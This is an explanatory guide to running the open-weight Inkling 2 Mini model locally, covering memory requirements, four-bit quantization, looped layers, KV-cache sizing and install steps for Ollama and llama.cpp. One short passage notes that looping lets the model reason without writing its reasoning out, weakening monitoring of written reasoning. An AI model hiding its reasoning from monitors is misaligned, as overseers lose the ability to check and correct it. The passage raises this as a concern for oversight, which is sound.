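# Running Inkling 2 Mini locally on MacBooks and the Nvidia DGX Spark

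## Inkling 2 Mini and the machines it is meant for

Inkling 2 Mini is a language model that anyone can download and run on their own computer. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released it on 20 November 2026. It takes in text and images and writes text. Its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) come to about 20 GB. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes it as "small enough to run on your laptop". It is meant mainly for Apple's MacBook Pro and the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that Nvidia sells for AI work.

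Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, founded the lab. Its first model, Inkling, came out more than a year later, in July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026). The Mini belongs to the second generation, which began on 5 November with a much larger model, Inkling 2 Small.

### The release and its terms

The Mini is an open-weight model, which means the lab has published the weights themselves rather than only offering the model through a website or app. Ollama's *inkling-2-mini*, the model's listing in a popular program for running models at home, gives the licence as Apache 2.0. That licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, as long as they keep the licence text and notices. Anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep using it whatever the lab does later. "Open weights" is narrower than "open source" in its full sense because it does not cover the training data.

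The weights are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Mini, a looped AI model* (Paul, 2026) lists two sets, one for the main model and one for a research variant meant for studying the model's unusual design, in which some layers run several times for each token. The Mini is also available on Tinker, the lab's hosted platform, which offers fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples). Tinker runs the model on servers the lab provides, so it doesn't have to fit on the user's laptop.

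Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Mini's context length, the most text it can take into account at once, is one million tokens. That is around 750,000 English words, or several long novels, at the usual estimate of three quarters of a word per token. A laptop may run out of memory before reaching that limit, since both the model and the text in its context take up memory.

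A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, or weights, and the Mini has 26.4 billion. It uses only some of them for each token because it is a mixture of experts. Many of its parameters sit in separate sub-networks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of these for each token. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini*, a software directory's summary of the lab's technical documentation, puts the number at 8 out of 128. The lab cut two thirds of the original experts during training and then retrained what was left on a trillion tokens from a larger internal model, according to *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026).

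The counts of parameters Inkling 2 Mini uses per token are often confused. The lab gives 3.4 billion "active" parameters, which counts each distinct weight once. It also gives 5.4 billion "weight activations", which counts a weight again each time a repeated layer uses it and is closer to the amount of work per token. Ollama lists the model as having 5.4 billion active parameters, while Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) gives 3 billion. The memory a buyer needs depends on the total of 26.4 billion parameters, not the active count, because the router may pick any expert for the next token.

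### Why a small model drew attention

Inkling 2 Small, despite its name, has 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Thinking Machines Lab first offered it on Tinker with closed weights, and promised in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) to release the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. People have since run it at home, but not on laptops or similar machines. The official files take about 393 GB, according to *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small* on RigBase, a site that collects measured speeds of models on home hardware. That is almost twenty times the size of the Mini, and about three times the memory of the largest DGX Spark.

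The smallest setup that RigBase lists as running the model fully in memory is a pair of DGX Sparks, which have 256 GB of memory between them. The 393 GB model would not fit, so the pair must have held a compressed copy. Two DGX Sparks would cost about $14,000 at October 2026 prices.

Most people had little direct use for the downloadable weights of Inkling 2 Small. Two weeks later the same lab published Inkling 2 Mini, which people could use on a plane. The lab's researchers did this on a MacBook Pro in airplane mode, and the model built a playable flight simulator, which Constantin and others put in their headlines. The Mini is clearly the weaker of the two models. The lab reports that it resolves 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software test, against 72.1% for Inkling 2 Small. Its score is still, by the lab's account, the best of any open-weight model under 100 billion parameters.

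### The MacBook Pro and the DGX Spark

In a desktop PC with a graphics card, the processor and the card have separate memory, and the card usually has less. Language models run best on the graphics chip, so the card's memory limits which models fit. The MacBook Pro and the DGX Spark instead have unified memory, a single pool that the processor and the graphics chip share. A Mac with 48 GB can therefore give a model far more memory than a typical gaming card can, although the operating system and open applications use the same 48 GB.

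Apple sells the MacBook Pro with several chips. The M5 Pro and M5 Max are the faster ones in the M5 generation, and the Max is the larger of the two. The chip mostly affects speed, while memory determines whether the model loads at all. Buyers choose the amount of memory at purchase and cannot add more later. Ollama lists a minimum of 32 GB for Macs, and TrustList attributes the same figure to the lab. This rules out MacBooks with 16 GB or 24 GB, so "your laptop" excludes many of the laptops people own. The lab's airplane demonstration used an M5 Pro with 48 GB, 50% more than the stated minimum.

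The DGX Spark is a desktop computer, 15 cm square and 5 cm high, built around the GB10 chip, which combines a processor and a graphics chip. NVIDIA lists it with 128 GB of unified memory and up to 4 TB of storage. Dell, ASUS, MSI and other manufacturers sell their own computers with the same chip.

Nvidia announced a 64 GB version of the DGX Spark on 2 October 2026, and *Bis zu acht Systeme im Verbund* (Schilling, 2026) reported that it would go on sale on a Friday that month. According to *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026), only Nvidia's partners sell it, and the 128 GB version stays on the market. Apart from the memory, the two machines are the same; *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026) calls the new one "otherwise identical".

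The smaller version exists because of a worldwide shortage of memory chips, which has pushed the price up twice in a year. NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) attributed the first increase to the shortage, and Funk reported the second. The last column below is the price divided by the memory.

| DGX Spark version | Date | List price | Price per GB of memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
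| 128 GB | At launch | $3,999 | $31 |
| 128 GB | February 2026 | $4,699 | $37 |
| 128 GB | October 2026 | $6,995 | $55 |
| 64 GB (partners only) | October 2026 | $4,999 | $78 |

The 64 GB version has the highest price per gigabyte in the table, but it is the sensible choice for someone who only wants to run Inkling 2 Mini. It has the same chip as the larger version, and 64 GB is more than three times what the weights need. The larger version is worth the extra $2,000 for running bigger models or keeping several models loaded at once.

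RTX Spark and DSpark have similar names to the DGX Spark but are different things. RTX Spark is Nvidia's line of Windows laptops and compact desktops, also with up to 128 GB of unified memory. The first desktops went on sale two days before Inkling 2 Mini came out. DSpark is a small helper model that comes with Inkling 2 Mini and helps it generate text faster.

### What happens when a model runs locally

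Running a model locally requires its weights and an inference engine, the program that loads the weights and does the calculations. Ollama, llama.cpp, vLLM and SGLang are engines that support the Mini, but the version has to be recent. *Inkling 2 Mini*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes software for running and fine-tuning models, tells users to pick a version of llama.cpp that can handle the repeated layers, because older ones cannot. In Ollama, a single command downloads and starts the model.

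The user downloads the weights once. Each time the user starts the model, the engine copies the weights from the disk into memory. This is necessary because the chip reads them again for every token it produces, and a disk is far too slow for that.

The engine first splits the user's question into tokens and passes them through the model's layers, a phase called prefill. The whole prompt is already known, so the chip can work on many of its tokens in parallel. It stores intermediate results for each token so that it won't have to calculate them again. The engine then writes the answer in a phase called decode. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the engine picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. Each token depends on those before it, so the engine can't do this all at once. A 500-token answer normally takes 500 such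 rounds, although helper models like DSpark can reduce the number.

Prefill mostly needs computing power, while decode mostly needs memory bandwidth because the chip must read billions of weights again for each token it produces. Memory bandwidth is the number of gigabytes per second that the chip can read from memory. A computer can be fast at one phase and slow at the other, so RigBase lists prompt processing and generation speeds in separate columns. Decode speed matters more to someone who asks a short question and wants a long story, and prefill speed matters more to someone who pastes in a 200-page contract and asks for one date.

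None of these steps involves a server. With a hosted model, the prompt travels to a data centre, the same two phases run there, and the tokens come back over the network, usually for a fee per token. Walker (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*, notes that code and files processed by a local model stay on the computer and that there are no per-token charges. Walker is writing about Nvidia's Windows machines, but both points apply equally to a Mac. Walker works for a company that sells the hardware, but both points follow from running the model locally. They hold only for work done on the computer itself. If the model is acting as an agent, working through a task in steps by running commands and using other programs, and one of those steps is a web search, the search terms leave the machine.

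### Four claims in one

"Runs on your laptop" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The most basic requirement is that the model fits in memory. Checking this is mostly arithmetic, but it takes more than comparing 20 GB with the machine's advertised memory. The official recommendation is 32 GB, while Unsloth offers compressed versions that it says will run in 16 GB.

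A model that fits in memory can still be too slow to be useful. RigBase's *Can my rig run Inkling 2 Mini?* (2026) lists independent measurements that include 20.8 tokens a second on a 16 GB AMD graphics card and 83.4 on an Apple M5 Ultra with 96 GB, using different versions of the weights. Both are faster than most people read, so either is fast enough for chat. But an agent that has to write 20,000 tokens to finish a programming task would need about 16 minutes for the writing alone on the first machine and about 4 on the second. Neither machine is a laptop, and the speed chart in the lab's announcement doesn't establish how fast the model runs on one, since it shows a theoretical maximum for a memory bandwidth of 614 GB a second without naming a computer.

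The flight simulator is some evidence that the model is useful offline, at least for writing code. Factual questions are harder because the model can't search the web in airplane mode. Thinking Machines Lab says that running layers repeatedly doesn't let a model store more facts, and that the Mini makes up for its limited knowledge by searching.

The last claim is that the user can supervise the model, which people rarely have in mind when they talk about laptops. A common way to monitor an AI agent is to read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The Mini's repeated layers allow it to do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which the lab itself raises as a concern for monitoring. A company that hosts a model can also log and screen what it does, but on a private MacBook the owner has to do this.

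## Why a 20 GB model calls for 32 GB of memory

Developers usually store each parameter of a language model in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that size, the 26.4 billion parameters of Inkling 2 Mini would take 52.8 GB. They take about 20 GB instead, mostly because the number format needs little more than four bits for most of the weights. The lab also kept the parameter count down by running some layers several times and cutting most of the experts.

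A Mac needs well over 20 GB of memory to run the model, because the model shares that memory with the text in its context, macOS and any other open programs. macOS also limits how much memory the graphics chip can use, and on a 32 GB Mac that limit matters more than the total.

### Twelve layers that run three times

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it a little using its own weights. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer runs once per token. A developer who wants the model to do more processing steps has to add layers, and each new layer takes up memory.

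Inkling 2 Mini is a looped transformer, which means that it runs some of its layers more than once per token, using the same weights each time. According to *Hill-climbing Inkling 2 Mini inference on one RTX PRO 6000* (Rogge, 2026), it has 24 physical layers, and the middle 12 run three times. Each token therefore makes 6 + 3 × 12 + 6 = 48 layer passes. On the second and third rounds, the middle layers process the output of the previous round.

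Looping saves memory for weights but not computation (Aleinikov, 2026, *Inkling 2 Mini & Looped Transformers*). With its 24 extra passes, the Mini does roughly as much work per token as a 48-layer model while storing only 24 layers, so it is slower than its size suggests.

A looped model falls short of a model with 48 separate layers in some respects. Thinking Machines Lab tested its research variant, which can run with different numbers of loops. More loops raised its scores on GraphWalks BFS and MRCR v2, which test how well a model handles long texts, but not on SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, which test factual knowledge. On a benchmark of step-by-step reasoning, the variant kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it had in training.

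### Cutting two thirds of the experts

Looping keeps the number of layers down, and pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, made the layers smaller. The model needs retraining after pruning because the router used to send some tokens to experts that no longer exist. Other experts now have to process those tokens, and they do so poorly until further training adjusts their weights. Thinking Machines Lab calls this retraining "healing".

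If the 128 experts left in each layer are exactly a third of the original number, each layer started with 384, the same number RigBase gives for Inkling 2 Small. Cutting experts that the router doesn't pick reduces the memory the model needs but not the computation for each token.

The published parameter counts allow an estimate of how much pruning saved. The model has 26.4 billion parameters and uses 3.4 billion of them for a given token. The other 23 billion belong to the experts that the router doesn't select, which are 120 out of every 128. All the experts together therefore have about 24.5 billion parameters, and the rest of the model, including the attention weights, router and vocabulary, has about 1.9 billion. With three times as many experts, the model would have had about 75 billion parameters.

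### Weights in four bits

Quantization means storing numbers in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, far too few to cover the range of weights in a whole model. Nvidia's NVFP4 format therefore divides the weights into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scale factor. Each four-bit number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and the chip multiplies it by its block's scale factor when it reads it.

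Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.09. Dividing it by a scale factor of 0.015 gives 6, the highest value available. Another weight in the same block, 0.04, becomes 2.67. The nearest value is 3, so the chip reads this weight as 0.045, an error of about 12%. Errors of this size are common in four-bit formats, and a model can tolerate many of them because each output depends on thousands of weights whose errors partly cancel.

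The scale factor takes up 8 bits per block, or half a bit per weight, so NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per weight in all. MXFP8 similarly stores 8-bit numbers in blocks of 32, which comes to 8.25 bits per weight. It is more accurate but takes almost twice the space.

Many models that people run at home were trained in 16 bits and later rounded to four. Thinking Machines Lab trained most of the Mini's weights in NVFP4 from the start, with the last four layers in MXFP8. Training could therefore adjust the weights to the coarse format, and the 20 GB release is the original model rather than a compressed copy of a better one. Training this way is hard. *Four Over Six* (2025), a paper on making NVFP4 more accurate, reports that the best training recipes of the time kept some layers at higher precision. They also switched to high-precision weights to repair the model, so the result was no longer a true four-bit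 model. Keeping the Mini's last four layers in eight bits is a milder version of the same precaution.

If every weight took 4.5 bits, the model would be 14.9 GB. The last four layers and the weights outside the experts make it larger. Hugging Face describes the NVFP4 and MXFP8 weights as expert weights, and RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Mini* lists the rest as 16-bit in an exact conversion of the model. The table below combines these formats with the estimate from the previous section and assumes that all layers are the same size.

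| Part of the model | Parameters | Bits per weight | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts in the first 20 layers | 20.4 billion | 4.5 | 11.5 GB |
| Experts in the last 4 layers | 4.1 billion | 8.25 | 4.2 GB |
| Everything else | 1.9 billion | 16 | 3.7 GB |
| Total | 26.4 billion | 5.9 on average | 19.4 GB |

That is close to the official figure of about 20 GB, which also includes the drafting model, DSpark. Unsloth's "lossless" version is larger than the original, at 24 GB, because it keeps the NVFP4 experts as they are but stores the MXFP8 weights in 16 bits. The same arithmetic gives 23.4 GB for this version. The extra bits don't make the model more accurate.

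Any one of these choices, undone, would leave a 32 GB Mac with little or no room for anything except the weights. These are again estimates:

| Version of the model | Size of the weights |
| --- | --- |
| As released | about 20 GB |
| With 48 separate layers instead of loops | at least 33 GB |
| With all the original experts | about 51 GB |
| With every weight in 16 bits | 53 GB |

### Which parameter count sets the memory

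The lab gives three counts, but only the total of 26.4 billion parameters matters for memory. The other two, 3.4 billion active parameters and 5.4 billion weight activations, differ because the model makes two extra passes through its middle layers. Each extra pass uses about one billion parameters, according to TrustList's summary of the lab's documentation.

Ganglani (2026) calls the Mini a "5.4GB model" in *Inkling-2-Mini Local AI Model Benchmark*, apparently mistaking 5.4 billion weight activations for a file size. A reader who believed this might expect the model to run on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

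All the experts need to be in memory, even though each token uses only 8 of the 128, because different tokens use different experts. If the router chose experts evenly, a given expert would have a 15 in 16 chance of going unused for one token, but only about a 4% chance of going unused for 50 in a row. After a few sentences, the model would have used nearly every expert in every layer. Real routers don't choose evenly, so some experts would stay idle for longer, but the engine can't predict which ones. If it left experts on the disk, it would have to keep loading weights in the middle of an answer.

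### The KV cache

The weights take a fixed amount of memory, but the KV cache grows with the length of the text, so pasting in a book takes more memory than asking a one-line question.

When a model processes a token, it looks back at earlier tokens for relevant information, a process called attention. For this purpose each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key determines how relevant the token is to a later one, and the value contains the information that the later token receives from it. Neither changes once the layer has computed it, so the engine can keep both in the KV cache. The size of the cache is:

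bytes = 2 × layers × heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Each layer divides its keys and values into several groups, called heads, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value has per head. Many models also have layers that use only the most recent tokens, so their part of the cache soon stops growing.

The first Inkling, a much larger model than the Mini, needs about 45 GB to store the keys and values for one million tokens, compared with almost 500 GB if all 66 of its layers attended to the whole text. According to Sebastian Raschka's notes on its architecture, 55 layers attend only to the last 512 tokens, while the other 11 attend to the whole text and have 8 key-value heads each. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the head size as 128. At two bytes per number, the 11 layers need 2 × 11 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 45,056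 bytes per token. The 55 short-range layers need 0.23 GB in total, however long the text is.

For a looped model, the formula normally has to count each pass through a layer as a separate layer. Keys and values depend on the layer's input, which differs on every pass, so each pass normally produces its own cache and the memory needed grows with the number of loops (Fu, 2026, *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing*). By default, the Mini therefore needs the cache of a 48-layer model, although it has the weights of a 24-layer one. In some looped models, the earlier passes can use the last pass's cache with no loss of quality, but this doesn't work reliably, even among models trained in the same way. Fu proposes a training method to make it work. Nothing the lab has said about the Mini suggests that it shares its cache like this.

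The Mini's exact cache size depends on its heads and on how far back each layer looks, but measurements on real machines give an upper limit. RigBase lists a setup that runs a 4-bit version with up to 458,752 tokens of context on two RTX 3090 graphics cards, which have 48 GB of memory in total. (Memory makers count in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than the decimal ones commonly used for files, so 48 GB of memory holds 51.5 GB of data.) The weights take at least 15 GB, which leaves at most 36.6 GB for the cache, or 80 KB per token.

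| Tokens in context | First Inkling, by the formula | Inkling 2 Mini, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 1.7 GB | 2.6 GB |
| 128,000 | 6.0 GB | 10.2 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 45.3 GB | 80 GB |

The figures for the Mini apply to the cache format that setup uses. Some engines store the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory. If that setup's engine does, a 16-bit cache could be up to twice as large as the table shows. An 8-bit cache, which the Mac engine oMLX offers, stays within the ceiling whether that setup used 8 bits or 16.

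If all 48 passes attended to the whole text and had the same heads as the long-range layers of the first Inkling, the cache would need 197 KB per token in 16 bits, or 98 KB in 8 bits. Both exceed the 80 KB ceiling, so the Mini must reduce its cache some other way, most likely with short-range layers, which both the first Inkling and Inkling 2 Small have.

Very long contexts work on a machine with enough memory. RigBase lists a 128 GB DGX Spark that processed a prompt of almost 950,000 tokens with an 8-bit cache. *Getting 101 tok/s from Inkling 2 Mini in vLLM on one GB10* (Anand, 2026) describes a setup with a more ordinary limit of 131,072 tokens, in which the Mini occupies 36% of a GB10 computer's memory. On a 128 GB machine that is about 46 GB, more than twice the size of the weights. A single user could manage with less, because vLLM reserves cache memory in advance and Anand's setup can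 serve four requests at once. But the same setup would not fit on a 32 GB machine.

### A budget for a 32 GB Mac

A Mac sold with 32 GB of memory has 34.4 GB in the decimal gigabytes used for file sizes. The table shows how that memory might be divided when someone runs the official weights with 32,000 tokens of context, enough for a long conversation or a modest programming task.

| Use of memory | Size |
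| --- | --- |
| Weights, including the vision component and DSpark | 20 GB |
| KV cache for 32,000 tokens | up to 2.6 GB |
| Working space while the model reads the prompt | about 1.5 GB |
| macOS | about 4 GB |
| A browser, an editor and other programs | about 4 GB |
| Total | about 32 GB |

The last two items are rough allowances, and a browser with dozens of tabs open can use much more than 4 GB. The vision component, which converts images into a form the model can process, is small. In Unsloth's version it is a separate 639 MB file that text-only users can leave out. Hugging Face describes DSpark's memory use as small too.

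The figure for working space comes from a measurement on a Mac. RigBase's *Apple M3 Max 40-core 128GB (oMLX oQ4e + MTP)* (2026) gives the peak memory of a 4-bit version as 18.0 GB with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and 19.7 GB with about 4,000. To cause that increase alone, the cache would need about 550 KB per token, seven times the ceiling, so most of the 1.7 GB must be temporary space for processing the prompt. Engines usually process long prompts in chunks, so this part shouldn't keep growing at the same rate. The whole program peaked at 22.45 GB, but the Mac had 128 GB, so the engine didn't need to save memory.

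The total barely fits, and macOS also limits how much of the unified memory the graphics chip can use, so that a demanding program can't leave too little for the rest of the system. llama.cpp prints this limit when it starts on a Mac. On earlier Apple chips, the limit has been about two thirds of the memory on machines with 32 GB or less, and three quarters on those with 48 GB. Apple could change these shares in any new version of macOS.

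| Mac's memory | In decimal GB | Default limit for the graphics chip | Left after 20 GB of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 GB | 17.2 GB | 11.5 GB | too small |
| 24 GB | 25.8 GB | 17.2 GB | too small |
| 32 GB | 34.4 GB | 22.9 GB | 2.9 GB |
| 48 GB | 51.5 GB | 38.7 GB | 18.7 GB |

The best explanation for the lab's figure of 32 GB is probably that it is the smallest common memory size at which the official weights fit within the default limit. The remaining 2.9 GB has to hold the cache and working space, which take up as much as 4.1 GB in the budget above. Using the full 32,000 tokens may therefore require raising the limit with one terminal command (the setting is `iogpu.wired_limit_mb`). The budget has room for this as long as other programs use little memory. A 4-bit version like the one on the M3 Max would just about fit without raising the limit.

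If everything running on the Mac needs more memory than it has, macOS compresses some of the data in memory and moves some to disk. The Mac doesn't necessarily crash, but it can become very slow, and so can the model if macOS moves part of it to disk.

### Macs with 24 GB and 16 GB

Unsloth's figures, 16 GB of memory or 24 GB for "full precision", are much lower than the lab's, mostly for two reasons.

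The 16 GB figure is for a smaller version of the model. Unsloth recommends the 4-bit version, which it lists as needing 17 to 18 GB, so a machine with 16 GB has to use a version with 3 bits or fewer and lose some accuracy.

The figures also differ in what they include. The recommended 4-bit file is 17.6 GB, so a requirement of 17 to 18 GB covers little more than the file itself. The "full precision" file takes up the entire 24 GB. Unsloth calls its figures a starting point and warns that longer contexts, images and other apps can use more memory. Its figures are best read as the memory the model alone needs, whereas the lab's 32 GB is the memory of a whole computer, including what macOS and other programs use.

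On a PC with a graphics card, the difference matters less, because the operating system and most other programs don't use the card's memory. RigBase lists a 24 GB RTX 4090 that ran a 22.9 GB exact conversion of the official weights at 57 tokens a second with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. The lab recommends 32 GB for graphics cards too, so its recommendation evidently includes some room to spare.

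A 24 GB Mac has less memory available for the model than that card, although both have 24 GB. The official weights exceed the default limit of 17.2 GB, and Unsloth's recommended 4-bit file exceeds it by less than half a gigabyte. Raising the limit would make room for the 4-bit file and a short context, with around 6 GB left for macOS and other programs. That could work for someone who closes most other programs first. Even with a very short context, the official weights would leave about 4 GB, and the "full precision" file less than 2 GB. A 3-bit version is the more comfortable choice on this machine.

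Fitting the model on a 16 GB Mac is harder still. The default limit is 11.5 GB, and the smallest of Unsloth's 3-bit files is 11.7 GB before any context. The 2-bit files, at 8.5 to 9.1 GB, do fit. RigBase has a measured result for a 3-bit file on a 16 GB AMD graphics card, but there too the model could use almost all of the memory. On a Mac, the same file would need a higher limit, and together with its cache and working space it would leave macOS 3 or 4 GB. When memory is short, Unsloth suggests using a shorter context or running fewer of the layers on the graphics chip. The second option moves part of the model into main memory on a PC, but a Mac's memory is unified, so there it gets around the limit without freeing any memory.

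Unsloth is right that some version of the Mini can run in 16 GB. On a 16 GB MacBook, this usually means running a 2-bit version with a short context and few other apps open, which is very different from running the model the lab tested.

### A long document on a 32 GB Mac

A 32 GB Mac cannot hold the million-token context. Even the first Inkling's cache, which is well below the Mini's ceiling, would need 45 GB at that length.

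A 200-page contract with 500 words per page is about 133,000 tokens. At the ceiling of 80 KB per token, the cache would be 10.7 GB. With the official weights and the working space, the model would take 32.2 GB, leaving 2.2 GB for macOS, which isn't enough. If the true cache is half the ceiling, the total is about 27 GB. That is still above the default limit for the graphics chip, but it would work with a higher limit and few other programs open.

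Under the default limit, a 32 GB Mac can hold the official weights and about 17,000 tokens, or 26 pages of the contract, if the cache uses the maximum of 80 KB per token. With Unsloth's recommended 4-bit file, it can hold about 47,000 tokens, or 70 pages. More will fit if the cache uses less than 80 KB per token. A user can also give the model the relevant chapters one at a time, which works well for finding a date but less well for checking whether two distant clauses contradict each other.

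Programming agents run into the same limit even when nobody pastes in a long document. Every file the agent opens and every error message it receives goes into the context, so a one- or two-hour session can easily exceed 17,000 tokens. The agent's software then has to drop or summarise older material, or the user has to start a new session.

By the same estimate, a 48 GB MacBook Pro like the one in the lab's airplane demonstration has room for more than 200,000 tokens under the default limit, enough for the whole contract and another 120 pages.

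## Versions for Macs, Nvidia and AMD hardware, and what smaller files lose

Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling 2 Mini's weights in one form, and other developers have converted them for engines and machines that can't use it. A user needs a version that their engine can read and that leaves enough memory for everything else.

vLLM and SGLang, which people mostly use on Nvidia hardware, load the official files. llama.cpp runs on almost any computer and reads GGUF, a format that packs the weights, vocabulary and settings into one file. MLX is Apple's software library for running models on its own chips. Ollama can use it, and so does oMLX.

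ggml-org, the group behind llama.cpp, had published a GGUF version by the day after the release, according to Local Model Watch's *Inkling 2 MiniのGGUF版が公開、1Mコンテキスト対応のMoEマルチモーダルモデル* (2026). Unsloth offers GGUF files in many sizes.

| Version | Size | Suitable hardware | Engine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official weights (NVFP4 and MXFP8) | about 20 GB | DGX Spark, Nvidia cards with 32 GB | vLLM, SGLang |
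| Ollama, standard build | 20 GB | Macs with 32 GB | Ollama |
| Ollama, MLX build | 20 GB | Macs with 32 GB | Ollama |
| ggml-org GGUF (IQ4_NL) | about 15 GB | Macs and graphics cards with 24 GB | llama.cpp |
| Unsloth GGUF, "lossless" | 24 GB | Macs with 48 GB, cards with 32 GB | llama.cpp |
| Unsloth GGUF, 4-bit | 15.7 to 17.6 GB | Macs with 32 GB, cards with 24 GB | llama.cpp |
| Unsloth GGUF, 3-bit | 11.7 to 13.6 GB | Macs with 24 GB, cards with 16 GB | llama.cpp |
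| Unsloth GGUF, 1-bit and 2-bit | 7.8 to 9.1 GB | Macs with 16 GB | llama.cpp |
| oMLX conversion, 4-bit (oQ4e) | about 18 GB in use | Macs with 32 GB | oMLX |
| oMLX conversion, 8-bit (oQ8e) | about 28 GB | Macs with 48 GB | oMLX |

The sizes for IQ4_NL and oQ8e are estimates based on 4.5 and 8.5 bits per weight. The oQ4e figure is the memory it used with a short prompt on the M3 Max that RigBase lists.

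On a 32 GB Mac, Ollama's 20 GB build is the natural choice. Unsloth's "lossless" file of the same model is 24 GB, which is more memory than macOS lets the graphics chip use by default on that machine.

### Which engines needed special builds

According to TrustList, the lab lists vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama and other engines as supported. In the first days, support often meant a test version.

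Ollama can run the model from version 0.40.17, but that release supports it only on Apple silicon. This rules out PCs and the DGX Spark, which runs Linux on an Nvidia chip, even though Ollama names the Spark on the model's page. 송 (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini, 32GB 맥이면 Ollama로 바로 실행…PC는 지원 안 돼*, reported on 25 November that Ollama had promised PC support without giving a date.

vLLM and SGLang supported the model in their nightly builds, which contain the latest code before a regular release. That was still the case on 25 November, when Rogge published his tests. The serving instructions available then were for Nvidia's B200 and GB300 data-centre chips. They left out workstation cards such as the RTX PRO 6000, which may need different low-level code.

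llama.cpp users needed a build that could repeat layers and read the scale factors of the NVFP4 experts. At launch, this code was in a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers had not yet accepted. Unsloth told users to compile that version themselves or download its prebuilt one.

It's less clear when regular releases of llama.cpp began to support the model. 송 relays a Japanese blog post saying that support was unfinished in both llama.cpp and mlx-lm (a tool for running language models with MLX). But by 21 November RigBase listed a result from llama.cpp b12600, which is how the project numbers its regular releases. Both could be true if llama.cpp supported repeated layers before it supported the NVFP4 experts, since that test used a 3-bit file.

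The installation commands on the page for Unsloth's *Inkling-2-Mini-GGUF* don't confirm that the current release of llama.cpp can load the file. Hugging Face shows nearly identical commands for Unsloth's *Inkling GGUF*, a version of the lab's first model. A user can try the current release and switch to Unsloth's build if the file fails to load.

### Installing the model on a Mac with Ollama

After installing Ollama, the user opens the Terminal app and checks the version with `ollama --version`. Anything older than 0.40.17 won't recognise the model. This command then downloads it and opens a chat:

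`ollama run inkling-2-mini`

The download is 20 GB and takes about 27 minutes at 100 megabits a second. Adding `:26b-a5b-nvfp4` to the name selects the MLX build. Both builds accept images without a separate download.

A 32 GB Mac can't hold the full context of one million tokens that Ollama lists. Typing `/set parameter num_ctx 32768` in the chat sets the context length to 32,768 tokens.

The model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it writes to itself before answering, is high by default. 송 notes that low or medium gives faster responses. For a quick question, lowering the effort may be more useful than switching to a smaller file.

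### Installing it with llama.cpp

llama.cpp takes more work, but it offers a choice of file sizes and shows the user every setting. Unsloth's instructions for compiling it are written for Linux with an Nvidia card. On a Mac, the user skips the lines that begin with `apt-get` and sets `-DGGML_CUDA=OFF`, because CUDA is Nvidia's software. llama.cpp then uses Metal, Apple's equivalent.

The user next downloads the model file, `Inkling-2-Mini-UD-Q4_K_XL.gguf`, and the image component, `mmproj-F16.gguf`. The program to start is `llama-server`, with `--model` followed by the location of the model file. Unsloth recommends these settings:

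| Setting | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| `--ctx-size 32768` | Reserves room for 32,768 tokens of context. Lowering it saves memory. |
| `--mmproj` | Loads the image component. Text-only users can leave it out. |
| `--temp 1.0` | Leaves the model's probabilities as they are. |
| `--top-p 1.0`, `--top-k 0`, `--min-p 0.0` | Switch off three filters that discard unlikely tokens. |
| `--n-gpu-layers 99` | Puts every layer on the graphics chip. The model has only 24, so 99 simply means all. |
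| `--parallel 1` | Handles one request at a time, so a single conversation gets the whole context. |
| `--jinja` | Formats messages with the template inside the model file. |
| `--host 127.0.0.1`, `--port 8080` | Accept connections only from the same computer, at port 8080. |

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives every possible token a score z, and the engine turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z / T), where T is the temperature. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1.0, they have 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5, so the engine picks the most likely token more often. llama.cpp has long used a default of 0.8, with some of the filters on, so someone who leaves these settings out may not get the behaviour Unsloth recommends.

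Once the server is running, the user can open a chat page in a browser at 127.0.0.1:8080. People who would rather avoid the terminal can use Unsloth Desktop, an app for macOS, Windows and Linux that downloads and runs the same files.

### Connecting a coding agent

A coding agent is a separate program that sends requests to the model. Ollama can start an agent and connect it to the model with one command. For example, `ollama launch claude --model inkling-2-mini` opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Inkling 2 Mini as its model. Similar commands work for OpenCode, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw.

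With llama.cpp, the user enters the server's address in the agent's settings, usually as 127.0.0.1:8080/v1. The server accepts requests in OpenAI's format, which many agents can use. 127.0.0.1 always refers to the computer itself, so the requests don't go over the internet.

The agent sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the agent runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The model only produces text, so the agent makes any changes to files, with whatever permissions the user has given it.

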